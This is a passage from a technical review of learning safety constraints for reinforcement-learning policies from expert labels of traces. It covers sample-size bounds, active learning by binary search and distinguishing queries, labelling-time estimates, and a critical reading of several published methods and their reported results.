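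Other theoretical work on temporal logic answers different questions. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) proves an error bound for a learner trained on formulas, not labelled traces. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) studies computing time. It shows that finding a formula that fits a set of examples is NP-complete for three common temporal logics when the formula may contain any number of operators such as "and" or "until", so no known algorithm is fast in every case, however many labels it has.

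Allowing larger formulas can increase computing time much more than the number of labels needed. Roy and Huang's learner lists candidate formulas up to a size limit. With a limit of 8 symbols, it generated up to 5.1 million formulas, and a run took about 8 seconds on average. With a limit of 9, one run generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 GB of memory. Under the finite-class formula, the larger list needs 406 random labels instead of 369. An engineer who is unsure how complex the rule is can therefore allow for a slightly larger formula without giving the expert much more work, though the computer may run out of memory.

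### When no rule fits every label

So far the hypothesis class has contained a rule that labels every trace correctly, but a class can easily lack such a rule. Suppose the 20 candidate speed limits are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and so on up to 10 m/s, and the true limit is 3.2 m/s. A run that peaks at 3.1 m/s is safe and one that peaks at 3.3 m/s is unsafe, but every candidate limit mislabels at least one of them.

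The learner can no longer discard a rule after one mistake, since even the best rule makes some. It has to estimate each rule's error rate and choose the lowest, and this takes many more traces. Opinion polls have the same difficulty: halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents. The corresponding formula is

m ≥ (1/(2ε²))(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ))

With this many labels, every rule's measured error is probably within ε of its true error. At ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1,337 labels for one blank with 20 values and 10,325 for sixteen blanks, both more than ten times as many as before. The guarantee is also weaker, because the chosen rule's error can be up to 2ε higher than that of the best rule in the class. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 now multiplies the number of labels by 25, to more than 33,000 for one blank.

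A fine list of values is therefore better than a coarse one, even though it makes the class larger. At a 5% error, making the list ten times finer adds only 46 labels to the number given by the original formula, and it lets the class include a rule that fits almost perfectly. A finer list doesn't help when the template has the wrong structure or the expert makes mistakes.

### Binary search on a threshold

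An active learner can find the speed limit with far fewer labels. It requests a label for a run whose peak speed is in the middle of the remaining range, then discards the half that the label rules out. Starting from 0 to 10 m/s, it requests labels for runs with peak speeds of 5, 2.5, 3.75, 3.125, 3.44, 3.28 and finally 3.203 m/s. The expert labels the runs at 2.5 and 3.125 safe and the others unsafe. After these seven labels, the limit must lie between 3.125 and 3.203 m/s. If peak speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 10 m/s, returning 3.125 m/s as the limit gives an error of 0.75%. The passive learner needed 299 labels to be 95% confident of an error below 1%.

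Binary search's advantage grows with the precision required. To get the error down to 0.01%, the passive learner needs 29,956 labels, while binary search needs 14 because each label halves the remaining range.

This works because the template is what Mohammadinejad and colleagues call monotonic, meaning that raising c never makes the formula harder to satisfy. A higher minimum following distance is harder to satisfy, but binary search works equally well there because one answer still rules out every value on one side of the value tested.

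With several thresholds, the learner can search for each one separately if it can keep the other quantities clearly within their limits. To find the braking limit, for example, it would request labels only for slow runs. This wouldn't work if the vehicle could brake hard only from high speed. Where separate searches are possible, sixteen thresholds with 20 possible values each would take five labels each, or 80 in total, compared with 1,019 for randomly chosen runs.

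Binary search also requires correct labels. The runs it selects get closer to the limit, and the last one in the example exceeds it by only 0.003 m/s, which a simulated expert can detect but a person watching the run can't. Mislabelling such a run does little harm because the remaining range is already narrow. An early mistake is more serious. If the expert called the run at 2.5 m/s unsafe, the search would settle just below 2.5 m/s, and no later label would reveal the error.

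Outside a simulator, producing the requested traces can be dangerous. Five of the seven runs in the example would break the safety limit, starting with one at 5 m/s. A more cautious plan is to increase the speed by 0.1 m/s at a time until the expert objects. This takes 33 runs, but only the last, at 3.3 m/s, is unsafe.

The traces can instead come from an archive of, say, 299 unlabelled runs drawn at random. The engineer sorts the runs by peak speed and uses binary search to find where the labels change from safe to unsafe. The change can fall in any of 300 places, so nine labels are enough to determine all 299 labels. The result has the same guarantee as labelling the whole archive. This suits projects where runs are easy to record and only the expert's time is scarce.

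### Halving larger classes

The same idea applies to classes without a natural order, provided the learner can find a trace that about half of the remaining rules classify as unsafe. If every question halves the version space, about log₂|H| questions are enough, or 23 for 5.1 million formulas.

*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (Huang and Jin, 2025) applies this strategy to decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about it. The worked example starts with 432 candidate trees over three yes-or-no features, and a program answers the learner's questions. Seven questions reduce the number of candidates from 432 to 216, 108, 72, 35, 17, 9 and finally 1. However, three yes-or-no features have only eight combinations, so labelling every possible input would have taken just one more question. The example shows that halving works, but the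 number of questions should be compared with the number of labels a passive learner would need, not with the number of candidates.

Roy and Huang's learner, which could construct any trace, needed 20.9 labels on average to learn target formulas of seven symbols, and between 13 and 32 in individual runs. These counts include ten random traces at the start. In every run, the learner found a formula equivalent to the target. For a class of that size, the worst-case bound for passive learning gives 369 labels on random traces, which would guarantee only that the error is at most 5%. Fewer might be enough in practice. The expert in Roy and Huang's experiments was simulated.

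The proven bound is much less encouraging. In the worst case, the number of questions needed after the initial traces is one less than the number of rules that differ in behaviour, because each answer may eliminate only one rule. A large class of rules could therefore require millions of questions. The shape of the unsafe region mostly determines how close a project comes to this worst case.

### When choosing traces saves little

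Suppose an industrial fan can run at any steady speed from 0 to 1,000 rpm. It may have a resonance, a narrow band of speeds at which it shakes dangerously, and all speeds outside that band are safe. Each trace records one run at a steady speed. If the band is 10 rpm wide, it covers 1% of the range and has 100 possible positions that don't overlap.

A "safe" label at 500 rpm, or at any other speed, rules out only one of the 100 places the band could be, rather than half of them. If the fan has no resonance, the learner needs 100 "safe" labels to establish that. This matches Roy and Huang's worst case, since there are 101 possible rules, one for each place and one for no band. A passive learner needs 299 random runs for a 95% chance of hitting a 10 rpm band, so choosing the speeds saves about two-thirds of the labels. Binary search on the vehicle's speed limit saved almost 98%.

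Sanjoy Dasgupta, who works on the theory of active learning, used intervals of this kind to show that letting an algorithm choose which examples to label doesn't always greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If the unsafe region covers a share ε of the traces, the algorithm may need about 1/ε labels to find the first unsafe one, however it chooses them. Once it knows one speed inside the band, it can use binary search to locate both edges to within 0.1 rpm with 14 more labels.

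A learner that starts with a known violation therefore avoids the search that needs many labels. In this example, an incident report, a near miss or an engineer's guess about where the fan shakes could save up to 100 labels. If there might be a second band elsewhere, the learner still has to search for it, and a known violation in the first band doesn't help.

The disagreement coefficient, which Steve Hanneke introduced, measures this difficulty. For a small error r, the calculation starts with the share of traces misclassified by at least one rule whose error is at most r. The coefficient is the largest value of that share divided by r, across all r above the target error.

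For the speed limit, a rule with an error of at most 1% must set its limit close to the true one. Together, these rules make mistakes only on the 1% of runs just below the true limit and the 1% just above it, so the ratio is 2 and the learner can ignore the other 98% of runs. For the fan, a rule that puts a 10 rpm band in the wrong place has an error of only 2%, because it misses the real band and raises false alarms elsewhere. But the wrong band could be anywhere, so together these rules make mistakes across the whole range, and the ratio is 50. With narrower wrong bands, it approaches 100. If the real band covered half the range, the coefficient would be only 4.

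The number of labels an active learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the disagreement coefficient. Calculating the coefficient exactly requires knowing the true rule, but a pilot gives a rough estimate. After a few dozen labels, the engineer can sample rules that still fit and check how many unlabelled traces they disagree about. If they disagree about only 3% of the archive, choosing which traces to label should save many labels. Disagreement about most of the archive means the learner hasn't yet located the unsafe region, and labelling traces at random would work nearly as well.

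### From labels to hours

Rare violations also raise the cost of ordinary labelling, because the expert has to go through many safe traces to find each unsafe one. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, give a formula for the time this takes:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time per label, ρ is the number of observations per violation, and N is the number of violations the learner needs. In their experiments, a person watched a program learn to play Atari video games and blocked any action that would lead to a forbidden outcome. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking. Two of the researchers did the watching, so the timings come from real people, though each label covered a single observation instead of a whole trace.

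In Pong, a simple tennis game, the program's paddle was not allowed near the bottom of the screen. Each label took a person 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was a violation, and the network needed 120 examples of violations to learn from. Multiplying these numbers gives about four hours of labelling. The trained network blocked every violation, including those attempted by a program that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden area.

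The program soon learned to avoid the forbidden area, which was bounded by a single line on the screen. Violations became about 600 times rarer, falling to roughly one in 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate that if the program had behaved that well from the start, collecting the same 120 violations would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 working days at eight hours a day. A safety rule can therefore take longer to learn from a system that breaks it less often.

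More varied violations also increase N. In another game, Road Runner, the rule was that the character must not die on the first level, where it could die in many different ways. About 20,000 labelled frames reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them. The rate was still 0.002 before the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels.

The same formula works for whole traces. If one trace in 200 is unsafe and the learner needs ten violations, the expert has to label about 2,000 traces, which takes about 11 hours at 20 seconds each. But 2,000 traces contain ten violations only on average, and there is nearly an even chance that they will contain fewer. To be 95% sure of getting ten, the project should plan for about 3,100 traces, or 17 hours. Testing the finished constraint requires more labels.

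Ten unsafe traces may not be enough. Suppose the learner returns the highest speed limit consistent with the labels, so that all its errors are missed violations. With ten unsafe traces, we can be 95% confident only that it misses no more than 26% of violations. Lowering that bound to 10% takes 29 unsafe traces, or about 5,800 labels and 32 hours of labelling. A template with more blanks would need more labels.

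Increasing the share of violations among the runs to be labelled usually saves the most labels. Saunders and colleagues suggest using programs that explore aggressively and so cause many violations early, or training a program in simulation to look for violations. An engineer with an archive of runs could first pick out those with hard braking or near misses. If one in ten of these is unsafe, finding ten violations takes about 100 labels, or 33 minutes. However, this sample doesn't resemble normal operation, so error rates measured on it don't carry over directly. It may also leave out violations that happen without hard braking.

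Labelling longer pieces of behaviour also saves time. Suppose isolated violations occur once in 100,000 frames, as in the later stage of Pong. If each trace had 500 frames, about one trace in 200 would contain a violation. Finding 120 violations at 20 seconds a trace would take about 133 hours, a twentieth of the time needed to label every frame. However, an "unsafe" label would not show which of the 500 frames was unsafe, and a neural network might need so many more violations that much of the saving would disappear.

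## Labelling a policy's rollouts in rounds

A policy keeps changing as it learns, and it may reach situations that no archived run contains. To cover these, an engineer can alternate between training and labelling, so that the expert always judges the current policy's rollouts. *Concurrent Learning of Control Policy and Unknown Safety Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, IEEE Open Journal of Control Systems, 2024) builds such a loop for constraints with a known template.

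### One round of the loop

The loop starts with a template and twenty traces that the expert picks from past runs, ten safe and ten unsafe. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner fits the template's numbers to all the labels so far.
2. A policy trains under the fitted constraint.
3. The expert labels 50 of that policy's rollouts.
4. If enough of the 50 are safe, the loop stops and returns the constraint and the policy. Otherwise the 50 traces join the data and a new round begins.

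In the first step, the learner scores each candidate set of numbers by its balanced error f, the average of its false-alarm and missed-violation rates on the stored traces.

Balancing matters more as the policy improves, because unsafe rollouts become scarcer. Suppose the data have grown to 400 safe traces and 70 unsafe ones. An extra false alarm then raises f by 0.125 percentage points, and an extra missed violation raises it by 0.71, nearly six times as much.

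The score depends only on which traces the constraint misclassifies, so it changes in jumps. In the speed-limit example, suppose the safe traces have peaks of 1.8 and 2.5 m/s and the unsafe ones have peaks of 4.0 and 6.1 m/s. A limit of 2.0 m/s flags one of the two safe traces and scores 25%. Every limit from 2.5 up to 4.0 m/s scores 0. The score is flat between jumps, so an algorithm that follows its slope has no direction in which to adjust the limit.

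Yifru and Baheri therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which needs no slope. It computes f for a few settings of the numbers, then fits a statistical model that predicts f for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The next setting to try is the one with the largest expected improvement:

EI(p) = E[max(0, f_min − f(p))]

Here p is a setting, f_min is the lowest score so far, and E is the average over the model's uncertainty. A setting can rank highly because the model predicts a low score there, or because the prediction is very uncertain. The search takes none of the expert's time, since each new score only requires rechecking stored traces.

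In the second step, the policy trains with an algorithm called TD3-Lagrangian. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques. Two neural networks estimate the long-run reward of each action, and the algorithm uses the lower estimate because such estimates tend to be too high. The Lagrangian version adds a network that estimates future cost, where each state that violates the fitted constraint costs 1. The policy then maximises

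reward − λ × (cost − d)

where d is the cost limit and λ is a penalty weight that rises while the cost exceeds the limit. Suppose one action brings 5 points of reward at a cost of 1, and a harmless action brings 3 points. The policy prefers the first action while λ is below 2 and the harmless one once λ is above 2. Yifru and Baheri set d to zero. Since the cost can't be negative, λ can rise but never fall, which probably encourages the policy to keep some distance from the fitted limit.

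The whole procedure is a bilevel optimisation, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another:

minimise f(φₚ, π*(φₚ)) over p, where π*(φₚ) is the highest-reward policy that satisfies φₚ

Here φₚ is the template filled in with the numbers p. Solving this exactly would require training a new policy for every candidate p. The algorithm instead fits p with the labelled traces held fixed, then trains the policy with p held fixed. The policy affects the next fit only through the 50 traces it contributes.

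Yifru and Baheri stop the loop when 90% of the rollouts are safe, or 75% in their hardest task. The learner fits the constraint's numbers before the expert labels the last 50 rollouts, and the loop ends without refitting them. Any violations in that last batch therefore don't affect the returned constraint.

### Results on three simulated tasks

The three tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. In Circle, a small robot earns reward for circling quickly but must stay between two boundaries. In Goal, it drives to a series of targets while avoiding eight round hazards. The learner is given the hazards' radius but not their positions. In the third task, the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, has a speed limit. A simulated expert labelled every rollout.

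Yifru and Baheri compare their policy with one trained for reward alone and one trained under the true constraint. The table gives reward and cost for no constraint, the learned constraint and the true constraint, in that order. Cost is the number of unsafe steps per episode at the end of training, averaged over three training runs.

| | Circle | Goal | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown numbers | 2 | 16 | 1 |
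| Average number of rounds | 9 | 17 | 6 |
| Labels, including the first 20 | 470 | 870 | 320 |
| Balanced error of the learned constraint | 2.5% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Reward (none / learned / true) | 111.3 / 57.0 / 54.9 | 28.2 / 16.5 / 11.5 | 10,371 / 2,115 / 2,676 |
| Cost (none / learned / true) | 390.3 / 8.39 / 1.41 | 48.8 / 24.3 / 4.9 | 957.6 / 0.62 / 1.67 |

At 20 seconds a trace, an expert would need about 2.6, 4.8 and 1.8 hours to produce these labels. The expert would work in batches of about 17 minutes, each after a training run of at least a million simulated steps, and so would have to stay available throughout the project.

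A real machine would also have to withstand the unsafe rollouts in the early rounds. A round of 50 rollouts that fails a 90% threshold includes at least 6 unsafe ones, and a round that fails a 75% threshold includes at least 13. Based on the average number of rounds, the loop therefore produced at least 48 unsafe rollouts in Circle, 208 in Goal and 30 with the half-cheetah before the last round.

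Yifru and Baheri write that their method reached zero violations per episode by the end of training in two of the three tasks, but none of their reported averages is zero. The half-cheetah's average of 0.62 is close, but Circle's is 8.39. They also describe the results as close to those under the true constraint, but their policy took six times as many unsafe steps as one trained under that constraint in Circle, and five times as many in Goal. Its 24.3 unsafe steps in Goal were still half as many as those of a policy that ignored safety.

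These costs are also hard to compare across methods. During training, the program counted violations of the learned constraint for Yifru and Baheri's policy, but violations of the true constraint for the policy trained under that constraint. The half-cheetah's 0.62 therefore leaves out steps that broke the true limit but stayed within the learned one. In Circle, the count could be too high or too low, because one learned boundary was too strict and the other too lenient.

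In Goal, where the error is 5.3%, five of the eight learned hazard centres lie within 0.2 units of the true ones. The other three are off by 0.33, 0.40 and 0.60 units, and each hazard has a radius of only 0.4. In the worst case, the learned circle covers just 14% of the true hazard. The three hazards with the largest errors are also the farthest from the centre of the arena, and the most accurately located one is the closest to it. The robot probably passes the outer hazards less often, so fewer traces help to locate them.

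### How a wrong speed limit can have zero error

The half-cheetah's learned limit was 3.3521 and its true limit was 3.2096, yet the learned constraint classified every test trace correctly. The speed-limit example shows how the loop can easily produce this result. Suppose the true limit is 3.2 m/s, and the expert has so far labelled a peak of 2.5 m/s safe and a peak of 6.0 m/s unsafe. The policy earns reward for speed, so it drives just below whatever limit the learner has fitted.

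| Round | Fitted limit | Peak speeds of the 50 rollouts | Labels | Limits that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.9 | All unsafe | 2.5 to 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.5 to 3.8 | All unsafe | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.35 | 3.0 to 3.15 | All safe | 3.15 to 3.5 |

The loop stops after the third round and returns a limit of 3.35 m/s. That limit is too high, but it classifies all 152 traces correctly because none of them peaked between 3.2 and 3.35 m/s. Only the slowest unsafe run narrowed the range in each of the first two rounds, and only the fastest safe run did in the third. The other 49 traces in each batch added nothing, since rollouts of the same policy tend to resemble one another. Binary search would have narrowed the range just as far with four labels.

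The loop corrects a limit that is much too high. A policy that operates close to such a limit exceeds the true one, the expert labels the rollouts unsafe, and the learner lowers the limit. This correction ends once the policy stays below the fitted limit by more than the remaining error, because its rollouts are then safe even though the limit is still too high. In the example, the policy stayed at least 0.2 m/s below a limit that was 0.15 m/s too high.

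A limit that is too low may never be corrected. If the learner had fitted 2.8 m/s in the third round, the rollouts might have peaked at 2.6 m/s. All of them would have been safe, and the loop would have stopped with a constraint that wrongly flags every run that peaks between 2.8 and 3.2 m/s. Only a policy that broke the fitted limit could have revealed the mistake. The left boundary in Circle, which the learner put at −0.93 instead of −1.20, may be such an error.

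The half-cheetah's reward also suggests that it stayed well below the learned limit. With the simulator's standard settings, 2,115 points over 1,000 steps correspond to an average speed of roughly 2.1 to 2.7 m/s. The policy trained under the true limit earned 27% more reward. A policy that made full use of the higher learned limit should have been faster than that one.

Yifru and Baheri don't describe how they chose the test traces for the half-cheetah. If these were also rollouts, some from cautious policies and some from the unconstrained one, their peak speeds would lie well below or well above the limit, and almost any limit in between would score 0%. A better report would give the range of limits that fit the labels equally well. Bayesian optimisation returns only one setting, so it doesn't show how wide this range is. With a single unknown number, an engineer can find the range by sorting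 the traces by peak speed.

The lack of precision may do little harm if the constraint is used only with the policy that trained under it. The risk is greater if someone uses it to train a more aggressive policy or to monitor a human driver, since either might drive right up to the limit.

Reusing a learned constraint has worked in at least one set of experiments. Chirra and colleagues learned a neural cost function from the rollouts of a simple robot that can only turn and move forwards or backwards, then used it to train a simulated four-legged robot without further labels. In their Circle task, the four-legged robot broke the true rule on 0.18% of steps, against 0.63% for one trained on the true cost, but it earned about a quarter less reward. In their Goal task, its cost was 37.3, under the limit of 40, and it earned 17% less reward. Their method tends to overestimate costs, so reuse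 mostly made the four-legged robot too cautious. Reusing a speed limit that is too lenient would make a robot less cautious than it should be.

### The 2023 version and its convergence proof

Yifru and Baheri's template fixes the constraint's structure in advance. *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2023) describes an earlier version of the loop that also learned the structure. That version used a genetic algorithm, which generated random STL formulas, discarded the worse half, and altered and recombined the rest. A formula's fitness was the number of safe and unsafe traces it classified correctly, plus the difference between the two groups' average robustness.

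The loop began with 1,000 random traces instead of 20 hand-picked ones, and a program again replaced the human expert. The tasks were small grid worlds in which an agent had to reach an unknown place within an unknown time. If the agent failed to do so, the run counted as unsafe, even if the agent did no harm. On the three grids, from smallest to largest, 73%, 87% and 91% of the first rollouts were unsafe, compared with 1%, 4% and 11% of the last. The learned formulas misclassified 2%, 4% and 6% of labelled traces.

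Labels on random traces were therefore not enough to produce a safe policy at the first attempt. The cause could have been a poor formula or a poorly trained policy, and the results don't show which. Comparing the two versions also doesn't show how many labels a template saves, because their tasks and fitting methods differed. By the finite-class formula, choosing among a million possible structures adds only about 276 random labels at 5% error, so searching for the structure would not by itself explain the much larger starting set.

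The 2023 article also offers a proof that the loop converges, but gives no bound on the number of labels. The proof has two halves: if the policy becomes optimal, the formula does too, and if the formula becomes optimal, the policy does too. Each half assumes the other's conclusion, so even if both were correct, a loop that starts with a bad policy and a bad formula might never reach either optimum.

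The first half also changes the definition of fitness. In the algorithm, fitness depends on how well a formula classifies the labelled traces. In the proof, it becomes a ratio of rewards:

F(π, φ) = R(π, φ) ÷ R*

Here R(π, φ) is the reward that policy π earns under formula φ, and R* is the highest reward any pair of policy and formula can achieve. The proof assumes that the optimal policy and the true formula earn R*, so the ratio of their reward to R* is 1. The expression doesn't involve the labels, so it can't show how the formula's error falls as the number of labels grows.

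The reward ratio can even favour the wrong formula. In the 2023 method, a policy's reward is the robustness of its trace under the candidate formula, plus 100 if the trace satisfies the formula. Suppose a vehicle's speed peaks at 2 m/s. Under a limit of 3.2 m/s, the robustness is 1.2 and the reward is 101.2, while under a limit of 10 m/s the reward is 108. The most lenient limit therefore gives the highest reward. Only traces labelled unsafe could rule out that limit, and the proof omits them.

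The article then gives an upper bound on the gap between the learned policy's reward and the best possible one:

C₁G + C₂(1 − Q) + C₃e⁻ᴴ

G is the coarseness of the grid, Q the quality of the learned formula, and H the amount of human feedback. The article doesn't derive the exponential in the last term, or give values for the constants or a unit for H, so it doesn't establish that feedback reduces the error as quickly as the term suggests. If H were the number of labels, ten labels would shrink the last term to less than 0.005% of its original size, and collecting 1,000 would be pointless.

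In the 2024 version, Yifru and Baheri drop the proof and acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a safe policy. The calculations for random traces don't provide a guarantee for planning either. They assume that the labelled traces come from the same source as the runs the constraint will later check, but the loop's traces come from a different policy in every round.

### Loops without a template

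Chirra and colleagues also alternate between training and labelling, but they fit a neural cost function. Their method gives every state in a trace the trace's label, then treats a state as unsafe if it has appeared in more unsafe traces than safe ones. If a harmless stretch of road appears in 30 unsafe traces and 20 safe ones, the learner wrongly marks it unsafe. If the next round adds 40 safe traces that use the same road, the counts become 30 unsafe and 60 safe, and the learner marks it safe.

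If a neural cost function wrongly marks a safe state as unsafe, new rollouts can correct the mistake only if the policy still visits that state. Training under the learned cost discourages those visits, so the false alarm can persist for the same reason that a speed limit can stay too low.

A very unsafe starting policy creates another difficulty. In Chirra and colleagues' driving tasks, an untrained policy drove so badly that every long trace would have been unsafe, leaving no safe traces for comparison. They asked for labels on single states instead. Yifru and Baheri guard against this problem by starting with ten safe traces.

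The closest recent follow-up is by Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*. Their loop needs neither a template nor a known cost limit, and their algorithm chooses which rollouts the expert labels according to how uncertain it is about them. A neural network estimates the probability that a run has stayed acceptable by multiplying one factor per step:

P(acceptable) = p₀ × p₁ × … × pₜ

Each factor pₜ lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the step hardly changes the verdict, while a low value marks a step that probably led to the violation. The cost of a step is −ln pₜ. These costs add up over the run, so standard constrained reinforcement learning can use them. To get at least 90% acceptable runs, the method keeps the average total cost at or below −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

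This condition is stricter than the target, since a single run that is unlikely to be acceptable can make a policy fail it. Suppose nine of ten runs each have a 99% chance of being acceptable and the tenth has a 10% chance. The average chance is 90.1%, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.24, more than twice the limit.

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks in which a run was acceptable if it had at most 25 unsafe steps. A program labelled the run as still acceptable or not at regular checkpoints, which came every 20 steps in the longer tasks. A 1,000-step run therefore had 50 labels, but a person could supply them all by marking the point at which the run became unacceptable.

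The policies stayed within the limit of 25 unsafe steps on average in each of the 12 tasks, using between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs per task. With only 1,000 labelled runs, they still stayed within the limit on average but earned less reward in every task. In one task the average was 22.1 with a standard deviation of 17.7, so at least one of the eight training runs must have ended above the limit. The counts of labelled runs exclude the labelled data used to train the network before the loop began. In four tasks where the researchers skipped this earlier training, the policies again stayed within the limit but earned less reward.

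A template appears to save many labels. For the half-cheetah, Low and colleagues used 2,749 labelled runs on average, or about 15 hours of work at 20 seconds each, while Yifru and Baheri used 320 labels with a template. But the tasks differ, as one rule allowed 25 unsafe steps and the other allowed none. Low and colleagues' method also had no prior information that speed was the dangerous quantity.

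Low and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a real person, who watched the half-cheetah and judged whether it fell over within 150 steps. After 100 labelled rollouts in each of three training runs, their method kept the robot upright more often than both Chirra and colleagues' method and a simpler baseline. The person didn't know which method had produced the rollouts in the final evaluation. A fall is easy to see, so the result gives little evidence of how well people could judge a rollout that slightly exceeds a speed limit.

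### Comparing rollouts with random traces

None of these experiments compares the loop with the same number of labels on traces gathered outside it, so it is unclear whether labelling in rounds improves the constraint or whether any few hundred labels would do as well. For the half-cheetah, a rough calculation suggests that random traces could do better. If 320 runs had peak speeds spread evenly between 0 and 10 m/s, the fastest safe run and the slowest unsafe one would be 0.06 m/s apart on average, while the loop's limit was off by 0.14 m/s.

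For 16 unknown numbers, the finite-class formula gave 1,019 random labels for a 5% error. The loop in Goal used 870 labels and ended with a balanced error of 5.3%. The two errors measure slightly different things, but the rounds don't seem to have saved many labels, especially since the formula covers the worst case.

Such a spread of random traces would be hard to collect outside a simulator. About two-thirds of the half-cheetah's 320 runs would exceed the speed limit, while an archive from a cautious system might contain none that did. Rollouts also show whether the current policy is safe, which an archive can't show.

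A fair comparison would fit one constraint to labels from the loop and another to the same number of labels on random traces, using the same template for both. A new policy would then be trained with each constraint. Counting violations of the true rule would show which policy is safer, and testing both constraints on runs close to the true limit would show which is more accurate.

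## Choosing which traces the expert labels

When a policy drives at nearly the same speed in all 50 rollouts of a round, the learner could have predicted most of the expert's 50 verdicts. A selection rule is meant to pick traces whose verdicts the learner can't predict. Researchers have tested several such rules, which differ in how they measure the learner's uncertainty and in what they require, such as a simulator or a complete list of candidate constraints.

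### Distinguishing queries

A label can shrink the version space only if some of the remaining candidates call the trace safe and others call it unsafe. Roy and Huang's learner constructs such traces deliberately. It works on traces of events and formulas of temporal logic, and it goes through these steps:

1. The expert labels a few starting traces.
2. The program lists the formulas up to a size limit, smallest first, and keeps those that fit the labels. The smallest becomes the working hypothesis.
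3. The program takes another formula from the list, called a rival, and searches for a trace that one of the two accepts and the other rejects.
4. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program deletes the rival without a question to the expert.
5. Otherwise the expert labels the trace, and the program deletes every formula on the list that gives the wrong verdict. If that includes the hypothesis, the rival replaces it.
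6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until no rival is left.

The search in step 3 builds traces one event at a time and tracks what each formula still requires. After a pickup, for example, the rule "a delivery follows every pickup" still requires a delivery. The search stops at the first trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. Since it tries short traces first, the expert gets a short one to judge.

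In the pickup-and-delivery example, the simulated user first labels two traces. Some labels later, the hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver). X means "at the next moment", so this formula requires a delivery strictly after each pickup. A rival formula also forbids another pickup in between. The two formulas agree on every trace of one or two moments but disagree on the three-moment trace pickup, pickup, delivery. The user rejects this trace, which eliminates the hypothesis and every other formula that accepts the trace. The run ends with the right rule after 16 labels, including the first two.

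Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas with a simulated expert. For 20 of them, the learner could ask about any sequence made up of three kinds of event. The other 16 belonged to small simulated worlds, such as an office and a taxi route, and the learner could ask only about traces that were possible there. The learner ran five times on each target and found an equivalent formula in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labels for the first group and 12.5 for the second, including labels for ten randomly chosen starting traces.

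Roy and Huang give 2.5 as the number of chosen traces in the simulated worlds, which is what remains after subtracting the ten starting traces from the label count. This is probably too low. Some of these runs used only five labels in total, fewer than the ten starting traces, so the label count seems to include identical starting traces only once.

For free traces, the number of labels can be compared with the number of questions that perfect halving would take.

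| Size of the target formula | Formulas generated, on average | log₂ of that number | Labels, on average | Labels beyond the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 55,800 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 536,000 | 19.0 | 18.6 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 3,944,000 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 10.9 |

For the largest formulas, the learner needed slightly fewer labels than perfect halving would take. This is possible because many of the four million formulas are equivalent, which leaves fewer distinct rules to tell apart. But about half of the labelled traces were random. Roy and Huang didn't test a learner that used only random traces, so the experiments don't show how many labels the choice of traces saved.

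A more elaborate way of choosing rivals made little difference to the number of labels. One version of the learner estimated how evenly each possible question would split the version space and first asked the one with the most even split. It needed 15.7 labels for free traces, against 16.2 when the learner took the smallest rival first. Each label removes every formula that contradicts it, so the answer to a question chosen to separate two formulas usually removes many others as well.

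Stopping early was a worse way to save labels. Under a "top-3" rule, the learner compares the hypothesis with only three rivals per round and stops when none of them leads to a question. This saved at most 2.5 labels on average for free traces and 3.8 in the simulated worlds. But when the learner took the smallest rivals first, it found the right rule in only 92 of 100 free runs and 40 of 80 runs in the simulated worlds. When it started with the rivals most similar to the hypothesis, only 64 of the free runs succeeded. The three most similar formulas were often the same rule written differently, so the learner stopped while rivals with a different meaning remained. Comparing every rival took no noticeable extra time, at about two seconds per run for free traces, so there seems to be no good reason to use the top-3 rule.

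A rule learned in one simulated world may fail in another. In the taxi world, a passenger has to be picked up before being delivered, so "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the passenger is picked up and then delivered" accept the same possible traces. Labels on those traces can't distinguish the two rules, and the learner may return either. If the taxi could later start a shift with a passenger already on board, the difference might matter. An engineer who expects the system to change should allow the learner to ask about some traces that are impossible today.

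The learner also needs a list of candidates that contains the true rule. In every experiment, Roy and Huang set the limit on formula size one above the size of the true rule, which a real project wouldn't know. If the true rule is larger than the limit, the learner may still finish with a different formula that fits every label.

Linard and Tůmová had already applied active learning to measured signals in *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020). As Roy and Huang describe it, that method grows a decision tree of STL conditions, generates signals for labelling and also checks whole candidate formulas. The check measures a candidate's distance from the true formula and returns a signal on which the two differ. This requires already having the true formula, and a person who can only say "safe" or "unsafe" can't do it, so Roy and Huang dropped the check.

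### What a correct hint saves

An expert who rejects a trace often knows why, so Roy and Huang let the learner query the expert for the reason in two stages. The first query covers the kind of problem: something that shouldn't happen, something missing, a wrong order, an unfinished task, or something that happens too often or too rarely. If the expert recognises one of these, the learner can request the requirement itself, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". A person or program then has to translate that sentence into a formula, and the experiments assumed that this translation was perfect.

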